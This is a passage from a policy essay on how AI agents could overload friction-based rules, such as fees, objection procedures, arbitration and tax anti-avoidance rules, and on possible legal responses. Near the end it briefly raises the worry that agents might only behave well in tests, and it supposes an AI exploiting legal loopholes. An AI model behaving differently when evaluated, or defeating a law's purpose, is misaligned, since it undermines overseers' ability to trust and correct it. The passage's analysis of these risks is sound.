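In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the cut. It found no discrimination and no conflict with EU law or international treaties, according to Waarderingskamer's *Aandachtspunten afhandeling bezwaar- en beroepsprocedures* (2025). But the cut does not apply to professionals who clearly don't work on a no-cure-no-pay basis, Taxlive reports. In September 2025 the court decided that the cut did not apply to a firm that charged €750 per car upfront in car-tax cases, according to *Bedrijfsmodel Bothof Services BV, met instapvergoeding van € 750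 per auto* (2025). Firms can therefore still earn the full award if clients pay a substantial fee first. Few homeowners would pay upfront, because the saving on a home is small.

### Which objections disappeared

The government told MPs in 2023 that about four in ten objections about homes succeeded at least in part. Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024) reports that 21.3% of the firms' objections made in 2023 about homes succeeded, compared with 41.8% of the others. The firms had an incentive to file for anyone who signed up.

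They still won a lower value for about 52,600 homes in the 250 municipalities studied. If the 118,000 objections that disappeared between 2025 and 2026 had succeeded at the same rate, about 25,000 more homes would have had their value corrected. Some of those owners may have objected on their own.

The regulator thinks owners remain well protected, because most municipalities are easy to reach and many correct mistakes without a formal objection. Schep, who writes on local taxes, is less confident. A phone call does not extend the deadline for objecting, so an owner who calls and waits for the result may lose the right to object. The official also knows far more about valuation than the owner.

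### What AI had to do with it

Schmitz and colleagues list the Dutch objections among the most serious of their 84 cases of flooding attributed to AI, but AI was probably not the main cause. Nearly half of the 2023 objections came from firms with an older business model, and a cut in those firms' income made their objections collapse in 2026, even though AI was far better by then than in 2023. AI may still have contributed, since the surge came a few months after ChatGPT's release.

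AI is a more plausible explanation for the rise in objections from outside the firms. These increased by 39%, from 132,000 in 2025 to 184,000 in 2026. More owners may have been writing their own with a chatbot, but the rise could also be due to higher values or to former clients of the firms now objecting themselves.

Part of the increase in owners' objections may also come from how officials count them. In a June 2026 letter to the finance ministry, the regulator, the Waarderingskamer, said that the owners' objections include ones that municipalities had handled informally. The published edition gives the same totals but omits this remark. If earlier counts excluded informal objections, part of the increase comes from the change in counting, and formal objections have fallen by even more than the table shows.

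An agent would easily get past the Dutch law because an owner can ask it to object without anyone depending on an award for income. The Netherlands has about 8.8 million homes, so if agents objected for one home in ten, municipalities would receive about 880,000 objections, more than in 2023.

### Fees for employment claims

A fee is harder for an AI agent to remove than effort. Bringing a claim against an employer in a British employment tribunal was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees. These totalled £390 for simple claims and £1,200 for others, including unfair dismissal and discrimination, with reductions for people with low incomes and savings. The government wanted users to pay some of the tribunals' costs, and hoped to deter weak claims and encourage early settlements.

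Claims to employment tribunals fell by roughly two-thirds after the UK government introduced fees. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and won in 2017. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they had been unlawful from the start because they prevented access to justice (*R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)*, 2017). The judges found the fall in claims "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that many people must have been unable to afford one (*Unison, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor*).

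The fees sorted claims poorly. They were not directly related to the sum in dispute, so small claims fell the most. Salter and Bryden (2017) point out that the statistics do not show weak claims falling more than strong ones, as they should have. The higher fee also disadvantaged women, because they brought more of the claims it covered.

Even good claims disappeared because the fee could make them not worth bringing. A government survey in 2013 found that only about half of the workers who won an award received all of it. Consider a worker who is owed £200 in wages and is certain to win. If the chance of getting back the £200 and the £390 fee is one in two, the worker gains £200 half the time and loses £390 the other half, an average loss of £95. An agent that wrote a perfect claim would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the worker wins.

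HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025) reports that the government consulted in 2024 on a much smaller fee of £55. With that fee, the same worker would come out £72.50 ahead on average, but someone with a 5% chance of winning £500 would lose about £27 on average. The smaller fee would therefore discourage speculative claims, while most good claims would still be worth bringing.

Ministers nevertheless ruled out a fee in October 2025. David Lammy, the justice secretary, called access to a tribunal a basic right that must stay free (Law Gazette, 2025). Between July and September 2025, individuals made 33% more new claims than a year earlier, while tribunals completed 10% fewer, and the number of open cases reached a record 52,000 (Law Gazette, 2025). The figures do not separate AI from other causes.

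The British and Dutch judgments suggest which measures courts will allow. The British government lost after charging the people whose rights were at stake. The Dutch government kept objections free and instead reduced what firms could earn from other people's rights, and the court ruled in its favour. The Dutch approach survived in court, but AI agents defeat it.

### Fees for official information

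In 2003 Ireland began charging €15 for each request for official information, unless people asked for records about themselves. It also charged €75 to have a refusal reviewed and €150 to appeal to the Information Commissioner. The commissioner, Emily O'Reilly, found that within a year total requests had fallen by more than half, and requests for non-personal information by three-quarters.

Fifteen euros is not much for one request, but a journalist may need to make dozens, many of which turn up nothing. The €150 appeal charge probably did more damage for its size, since officials who wrongly refused a request knew that few people would pay to contest it.

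Ireland abolished the €15 charge in 2014 and reduced the others. Requests rose by 38% the following year, though the same law had extended the right to more public bodies. An agent would not have lowered the charge, but it could have reduced waste by checking what was already public and writing a precise request.

Australia proposed a similar charge in September 2025, along with a ban on anonymous requests and a power to refuse any request that would take more than 40 hours to process. Ministers said AI bots were generating many of the anonymous requests. By the end of the year the conservative opposition and the Greens both opposed the bill, which left it without a majority in the Senate.

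Each part of the Australian proposal would deal with a different problem. The charge would make bulk requests expensive. The ban on anonymity would stop one person from posing as hundreds, but also deter people who fear reprisals from the office they are asking about. The 40-hour limit would block the long requests that chatbots write, but an agent could get around it by splitting a request into several that each took 39 hours, unless officials were allowed to add them together. A journalist investigating a complicated failure would also run into the limit, and would find it harder to justify splitting the request.

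### Delayed flights

Another approach is to reduce what people can claim. Under a 2004 EU law and later court rulings, airlines owe passengers who arrive at least three hours late between €250 and €600, unless the cause was outside the airline's control. Many passengers never claim, but firms such as AirHelp will do it for them online, typically for a quarter or more of the money. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that airlines cannot forbid passengers to transfer their claims to such firms.

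In June 2025 EU governments agreed to raise the delay that entitles passengers to compensation from three hours to four for shorter flights and six for long ones, with payments of €300 and €500. Consumer groups objected that most passengers who now qualify would lose their right to compensation. In January 2026 the European Parliament voted to keep the three-hour threshold. Such disputes go to conciliation, the last stage of EU lawmaking, where a proposal lapses unless both sides accept a joint text.

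A higher delay threshold excludes careful and careless passengers equally, and an agent can't get around it because it can't change how late a flight was. Raising the threshold reduces the right to compensation so that airlines can afford to have more people use it, but doesn't make claiming any harder.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 passengers on short flights arrive more than three hours late, 600 of them by less than four hours. With a three-hour threshold, if 40% of the passengers claim €250 each, the airlines pay €100,000. With a four-hour threshold, only 400 passengers are entitled to compensation, but if agents claim €300 for each of them, the airlines pay €120,000. That is €20,000 more than before, even though most passengers have lost their right to compensation. If the threshold stayed at three hours and everyone claimed €250, the airlines would pay €250,000.

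### Mass arbitration

American companies have had a similar problem with their own contracts. Many require customers and workers to settle disputes one by one through arbitration, a private alternative to court, instead of suing as a group. To make these clauses acceptable, companies often promised to pay most of the arbitration fees. This cost them little because hardly anyone went to arbitration over a small sum.

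Around 2018, law firms began recruiting clients online and filing thousands of arbitration demands at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, as its contract required. The company's filing fees, at $1,900 per courier, came to about $9.5 million before anyone had heard a case. Amazon, facing about 75,000 demands over its Alexa voice assistant, dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 and let customers sue.

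Other companies rewrote their arbitration clauses. Some now require each person to send a detailed notice and attend a call before filing. Others let similar claims proceed only in small batches while the rest wait. Verizon's clause allowed ten at a time. In 2022 a federal judge in California refused to enforce it, noting that some 2,700 customers might wait 156 years for the last decision. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected Ticketmaster's new rules for mass claims as unfair to customers.

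Arbitration providers changed their fees too. Since 2024 the American Arbitration Association, the largest provider, has charged a single fee of about $11,000 to open a mass case, most of which the company pays, and has postponed the fee for each individual claim. This removes much of the pressure on a company to settle before anyone has examined the claims.

Agents might get past these rules because companies and providers wrote them for law firms. The association treats claims as a mass case when at least 25 similar claims have the same or coordinated lawyers. If 5,000 couriers each asked their own agent to file, they might have no lawyer in common, and the company would then owe the ordinary fee for each claim. A required call would still slow couriers down if they had to join it themselves, and it would deter those who cannot take an hour off work or do not want to argue with a company's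 lawyer.

### Fees, caps, identity checks and visits

| Measure | What it stops | Whom it keeps out | Can a capable agent get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Speculative claims and bulk filing | People with small claims or little money | No, though it can apply for a waiver |
| Cap per person | One person filing many times | People with many real grievances, and journalists | Yes, if many people file once each |
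| Identity check | Invented applicants | People who need anonymity or lack documents | Yes, if its user approves the request |
| Step in person | Most people with little to gain | People who are ill, live far away or cannot leave work | No |
| Lower award for firms | Firms that live on the award | People who would not claim without a firm | Yes, since it needs no award |

A cap on filings per person suits cases where one person files many times, such as someone who sends a council fifty information requests in a month. It needs an identity check, or the same person can file under fifty names. A cap would not have reduced the Dutch surge in objections to home valuations, because an owner normally has one home and one valuation a year to object to. It would also do little in the American federal courts, where most people whose complaints look AI-written have never sued before.

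Identity checks matter most where a false applicant can collect money or distort a count, as in public consultations. Agents help impostors as well as honest applicants, so governments will probably need more of these checks. But the checks have little effect on total demand, because they don't screen out real people, such as a Dutch homeowner who objects through an agent.

Fees and required visits both limit demand, but fees are easier on the rich, and visits are easier on people with time and good health. Requiring a visit sorted applicants well in the Indonesian cash programme, but closing American disability offices sorted them badly.

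Offices can reduce the harm from a fee by returning it to everyone who wins. If Dutch owners had to deposit €20, objecting at the firms' success rate of 21.3% would be worthwhile only for a saving above about €74. At the 41.8% success rate of other objections, a saving of €28 would be enough. The deposit discourages people with weak cases most, and it would work better if agents estimated their users' chances honestly. Owners who are poor or very cautious would still be put off objecting, and an office that decided its own cases would profit from rejecting objections.

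## Rules written to hold when everyone uses them in full

Fees, visits and deposits put back some of the effort that AI agents remove. A government can instead change a rule so that its cost and purpose no longer depend on how many people bother to use it.

### Paying without a claim

Since 2015, most parents of a newborn in Austria have not had to apply for the family allowance. The registry office records the birth, and the tax office checks whether the parents qualify and starts paying.

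Since 2017 the Austrian tax office has also paid many refunds without a claim. Employers withhold tax each month as if the pay would last all year, so someone who worked for only part of the year has usually paid too much. If that person has no other income and has not filed a return by the end of June, the office works out the refund from the employer's records and pays it. Anyone who is due more, for example because of work expenses, can still file within five years. For everyone else, an agent can add almost nothing, and there is no final step to get stuck at like the one that cut enrolment in Massachusetts.

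How far this can go depends on the data a state holds. A birth is a single event that a registry already records, but Pension Credit depends on a couple's joint income, their savings and whether either of them cares for someone. The British state gets regular figures from employers and pension funds, but it has no register of who lives with whom.

The United States ran into a similar limit in 2021, when it paid parents a tax credit of up to $300 a month for each child. About 35 million families got the money automatically, mostly because they had filed a recent tax return. Families that had not filed, many of them very poor, had to sign up. Child poverty, on the measure that counts such payments, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the monthly payments ended. Automatic payment explains only part of the fall, because Congress had also raised the amount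 and extended the full credit to parents with no earnings.

Automatic payment also makes the government face the full cost of a benefit at once. In 2022/23 pensioners drew 78% of the Pension Credit available to them. To pay everyone from the same budget, the government would have had to cut awards by 22% on average, which existing claimants would have noticed. Ministers would have had to choose openly between that cut and a larger budget. The designers of a new benefit can avoid this problem by setting the rate on the assumption that everyone will get it.

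Automation can also spread mistakes. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government estimated what people had earned in each fortnight on benefits by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. It then unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, many of whom had earned their money in months when they were not claiming benefits. Most of the harm came from using poor data to take money back. A state would do much less damage if it used such data only to pay people, let them correct it and covered the cost of its own errors, though it would sometimes pay too much.

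### Tax returns that arrive filled in

Denmark has sent out pre-filled tax returns since the late 1980s. Employers, banks and pension funds report their figures to the tax authority, which calculates the tax and publishes the result online each spring. A person with ordinary income who agrees with the figures doesn't have to do anything.

Reporting by third parties also protects revenue. In an experiment with about 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011, the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority and used audits to measure evasion. They found almost none on income that a third party had reported, and a good deal on income that people reported themselves. Because the authority already has the third-party figures, a dishonest agent could do little about them, but it could still overstate items that Danes enter themselves, such as the commuting deduction.

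Pre-filling would be harder in the United States. The tax authority has the wage figures for millions of simple returns, but it does not know where a child lived, which decides many claims to the tax credit for low earners. About a fifth of eligible people do not claim that credit, so paying it automatically would also cost the government more.

Critics of pre-filled returns fear that people will accept a figure that leaves out something in their favour. The worry is reasonable when only the tax authority has checked the return, but an agent could look for missing deductions in a few minutes. If many agents found the same ones, the authority could add them for everyone.

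### Judging what a plan is for

People can still exploit the wording of a rule that pays everyone automatically. Tax systems deal with this partly through standards that let officials and judges consider the purpose of a taxpayer's plan.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, introduced in 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the saving from an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the purpose of the tax provisions involved. This wording protects taxpayers, who win if informed people could reasonably disagree about the plan. Before using the rule, the authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a scheme that sought to avoid tax on staff earnings by rewarding employees with gold bullion they could quickly sell. Since 2016 a taxpayer who loses under the rule has also faced a penalty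 of 60% of the tax.

American courts developed a similar standard, the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from the tax saving and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. For individuals, the code applies the doctrine only to business and investment transactions.

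Neither standard covers the planning that agents are likely to spread most widely. A saver who moves money into a tax-free account is using it as the legislature intended. An investor who replaces one index fund with another probably passes too, since the new fund is a real investment. If such planning costs the government too much, the legislature has to change the rule, for instance by taxing short-term and long-term gains at the same rate. That would remove most of the benefit of switching funds, just as charging drivers for a whole area removes most of the benefit of a detour.

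Standards suit rare and unusual cases, and in 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained why in terms of cost. A legislature that writes a precise rule works out what the law requires once. Under a standard, someone has to work it out again for each case, which costs less than writing a rule if there are ten cases and much more if there are a million.

A tougher penalty helps little if the authority can check only a few users. The table shows the expected cost of being caught for the earlier example, a plan that saves $1,000 and has a 30% chance of surviving in court.

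| Penalty on top of the tax | Authority checks 1% of users | Authority checks every user |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.40 | $840 |
| 40% | $9.80 | $980 |
| 60% | $11.20 | $1,120 |

When the authority checks 1% of users, even the 60% penalty makes almost no difference. The plan loses money on average only when the authority checks everyone and charges 60%. So the authority needs a way to find users with little effort and decide their cases together. Since 2016 British law has allowed it to apply the panel's opinion on one arrangement to equivalent ones. That works well if a million people use the same plan, but if each person's agent writes a slightly different one, officials must first show that the plans are equivalent, and the taxpayers' agents can contest every comparison.

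### Making people report their schemes

Disclosure rules help the tax authority find people who use tax avoidance schemes. Since 2004, British promoters have had to report schemes with certain features, usually within five days of offering them. The tax authority gives each scheme a number, and users must put it on their tax returns. Since 2014 the authority has also been able to demand the disputed tax before the case is over, so users can no longer count on keeping the money during a long dispute.

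Early warning can also let a government act quickly. In February 2012 the British government blocked two tax schemes that Barclays had disclosed, backdating one of the changes to the previous December. It said the changes protected more than £500 million in tax. Businesses dislike backdated law because they cannot plan around it, but a government can reduce the unfairness by announcing a change and applying it only from that day.

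Promoters reported hundreds of schemes a year at first but only a handful in recent years. The rules may have ended the trade in the worst schemes, or the remaining promoters may have stopped reporting theirs. The authority has since named promoters who, it says, sold schemes without disclosing them, so concealment probably explains some of the decline.

A homeowner whose agent invents a plan has no promoter in the ordinary sense. The company that runs the agent may be the only party that can see it giving the same advice to 50,000 people. A government could require the company to report such a plan and give its users the plan's number. The company would not have to hand over names or conversations, which answers much of the privacy objection. The duty would be very hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

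### Testing a bill before it becomes law

Estonia's parliament recently made a drafting mistake that AI could have caught. It meant to cut the tax on online gambling in stages from 6% to 4%, but the text for 2026 mentioned games of skill and left out games of chance, so online casinos owed nothing. According to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article on the episode, this cost about €2 million a month.

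Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave the old law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether the texts contained inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately. Ilves already knew there was one, so this was an easier test than checking a bill that may be sound. He then spent three or four hours building a website, Apsakaleidja, that runs every draft bill through AI. Officials said they had already used it to correct other bills.

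The site is a rough tool. It reads only the draft, not the law that the draft would change, and Ilves admits that some of the problems it rates as high risk are very pedantic. It also has to be run on the right version of a bill. Tanel Tein, a leading lawmaker on the bill, told ERR News (*Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*) that the wrong words entered the text in September, disappeared in November and came back in the version for the second reading.

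Correcting the mistake took time even though everybody wanted it corrected. The casinos were willing to keep paying, but the finance ministry said it could not treat voluntary payments as tax, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*. The plan was to restore the tax from April. At the estimated €2 million a month, the loss by then would be about €6 million.

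Other legislatures use AI for related work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes an Italian project that checks bills against drafting standards, and a tool in the Italian Senate that groups similar amendments. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on the notes that explain each clause. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has urged parliament to consider using AI to avoid errors. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU plans to use AI to improve laws* that the European Commission plans tools to detect inconsistencies in EU law.

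These projects look for errors and overlaps, but a law can be consistent and still have loopholes that let people defeat its purpose. The closest thing to a trial on current law comes from German researchers whom Schneier quotes in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026). They used language models to find what they call a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law, none previously recorded as far as they know. They published only those that they thought would cause no serious harm. They also note that courts block most such exploits by interpreting the law, so a loophole that a model finds may not hold up in court.

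Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to test a rule before it takes effect, with experts checking whether the plans it finds would work. Drafters would have to repeat the search after every patch, because patches often banned the wording of a plan without blocking its mechanism. Fratrič and colleagues want such tools to be available to the public as well, so that more people can evaluate tax law.

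Drafters have advantages over taxpayers who look for ways around a rule. They can search for loopholes in private before anyone else sees the text, and they can rewrite the rule to close the ones they find. They can also afford to spend far more on testing one important clause than a single taxpayer would.

A legislature usually passes a bill once, but people can then search it for gaps for years, using better and better models. Lobbyists who find a gap in the draft have a strong incentive to keep quiet about it. Parliaments therefore need to keep testing laws after passing them, and to give ministers or regulators limited powers to correct gaps quickly. These powers move decisions away from elected members, so it would be sensible for a correction to lapse unless parliament confirms it.

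Using AI to write bills may make matters worse. American congressional lawyers say they take longer to fix an AI-drafted bill than to write one themselves (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). That leaves them less time to look for loopholes.

### Duties on agents and the companies behind them

Another approach is to regulate the agent. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that meet them. Such an agent would be loyal to its user but refuse to break the law, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break it when told to. Earlier scholars imagined programming a few legal rules into a machine, but current models can read statutes and look up new ones.

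The proposal focuses on high-stakes settings, above all government, where officials often have immunity and lawsuits are a weak safeguard. It covers core parts of the law, such as constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues see it as a complement to holding users and developers liable.

An agent like this would refuse to forge a medical certificate or report hours nobody had worked. But it would not reduce lawful claims or tax avoidance, because both are legal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about an AI that knows all the world's financial information and laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". The predicted result is a series of new loopholes, some of which no human would understand. Threatening such an agent with sanctions would not help, because it breaks no rule.

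Developers could go further and build agents that respect the purpose of a law. *Superintelligence and Law* considers agents that regard themselves as bound by the law, but doubts that researchers could tell them apart from agents that merely behave well in tests. It would also be unfair for an agent to withhold a lawful plan because it disapproved, since people are generally entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax. The agent would be replacing the legislature's judgment with its own, and its user might switch to a less scrupulous one. A more modest duty would be to warn the user that a plan relies on a gap in the law and that a court might reject it.

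American law already holds paid tax preparers to a comparable standard. A preparer who takes a position without substantial legal support and does not disclose it can owe the greater of $1,000 or half the fee for the return. Preparers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit for a client must also ask about eligibility and keep records, or face a penalty of more than $600 for each failure. A duty to ask would suit AI agents, since the ones Propel tried on food-stamp forms guessed instead of asking.

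The size of the penalty would need rethinking for software. A penalty of half the fee might be a few cents for an agent that files thousands of forms under one subscription. A fixed $1,000 penalty would total $1 billion if the same bad position appeared on a million returns. Lawmakers would probably want to penalise the underlying error once, based on how much tax it cost. They would also have to decide when a company counts as a preparer if the taxpayer operates its software.

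Liability has not made human preparers reliable. In 2014 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as taxpayers at 19 preparers' offices. Only two calculated the right refund. An agent is easier to supervise in one respect, because a regulator can test it on thousands of invented taxpayers before the filing season begins.

Officials cannot enforce any of these duties unless they know that an agent is acting and for whom. On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to let people register an "agent code" (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). The code is meant to distinguish what a person does from what an agent does on that person's behalf (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). At first, only individuals could register, with one agent each. Experts warned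 that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). A code would help an office count requests from registered agents, but someone who wants to hide an agent can leave it unregistered and let it use their own login.

### Whether to keep some friction

Some activities do little harm when a few people take the trouble to do them but a lot of harm when everyone does. Mowshowitz argues that legislators can reasonably want such an activity to be legal but annoying, rather than banned or effortless. He also thinks harmful behaviour should always be more trouble than the useful alternative. If officials must impose friction, charging money is better than requiring extra work, because somebody else receives the money while nobody benefits from the lost time.

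That argument works best for conduct that burdens others, such as driving through a residential street or sending an office fifty near-identical requests. It also applies to hurdles that sort people well, as the Kenyan vouchers did.

The case for friction is much weaker for money that the law has already awarded. If a legislature wants to spend less on a benefit, it can lower the payment or narrow the eligibility rules, and voters can see what it did. Friction reduces spending without a vote, often by keeping the benefit from the people it is meant for.

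The Medicaid forecast is a good test of this objection. CMS expects about 6% of adults in the expansion group to lose coverage because of paperwork, even though they comply with the rules or are exempt. Congress could have saved roughly the same amount without any forms by removing 6% of entitled people by lottery, but it is hard to imagine a legislature voting for that.

Defenders of the paperwork can answer that a lottery would be worse, because it would remove seriously ill people as often as people who ignore the letter because they have other insurance. They are right if the paperwork mostly removes people who don't need the coverage, but CMS could not tell whether the people who drop out cost less than average. A government that wants to keep paperwork as a way of sorting people should have to show whom it removes.
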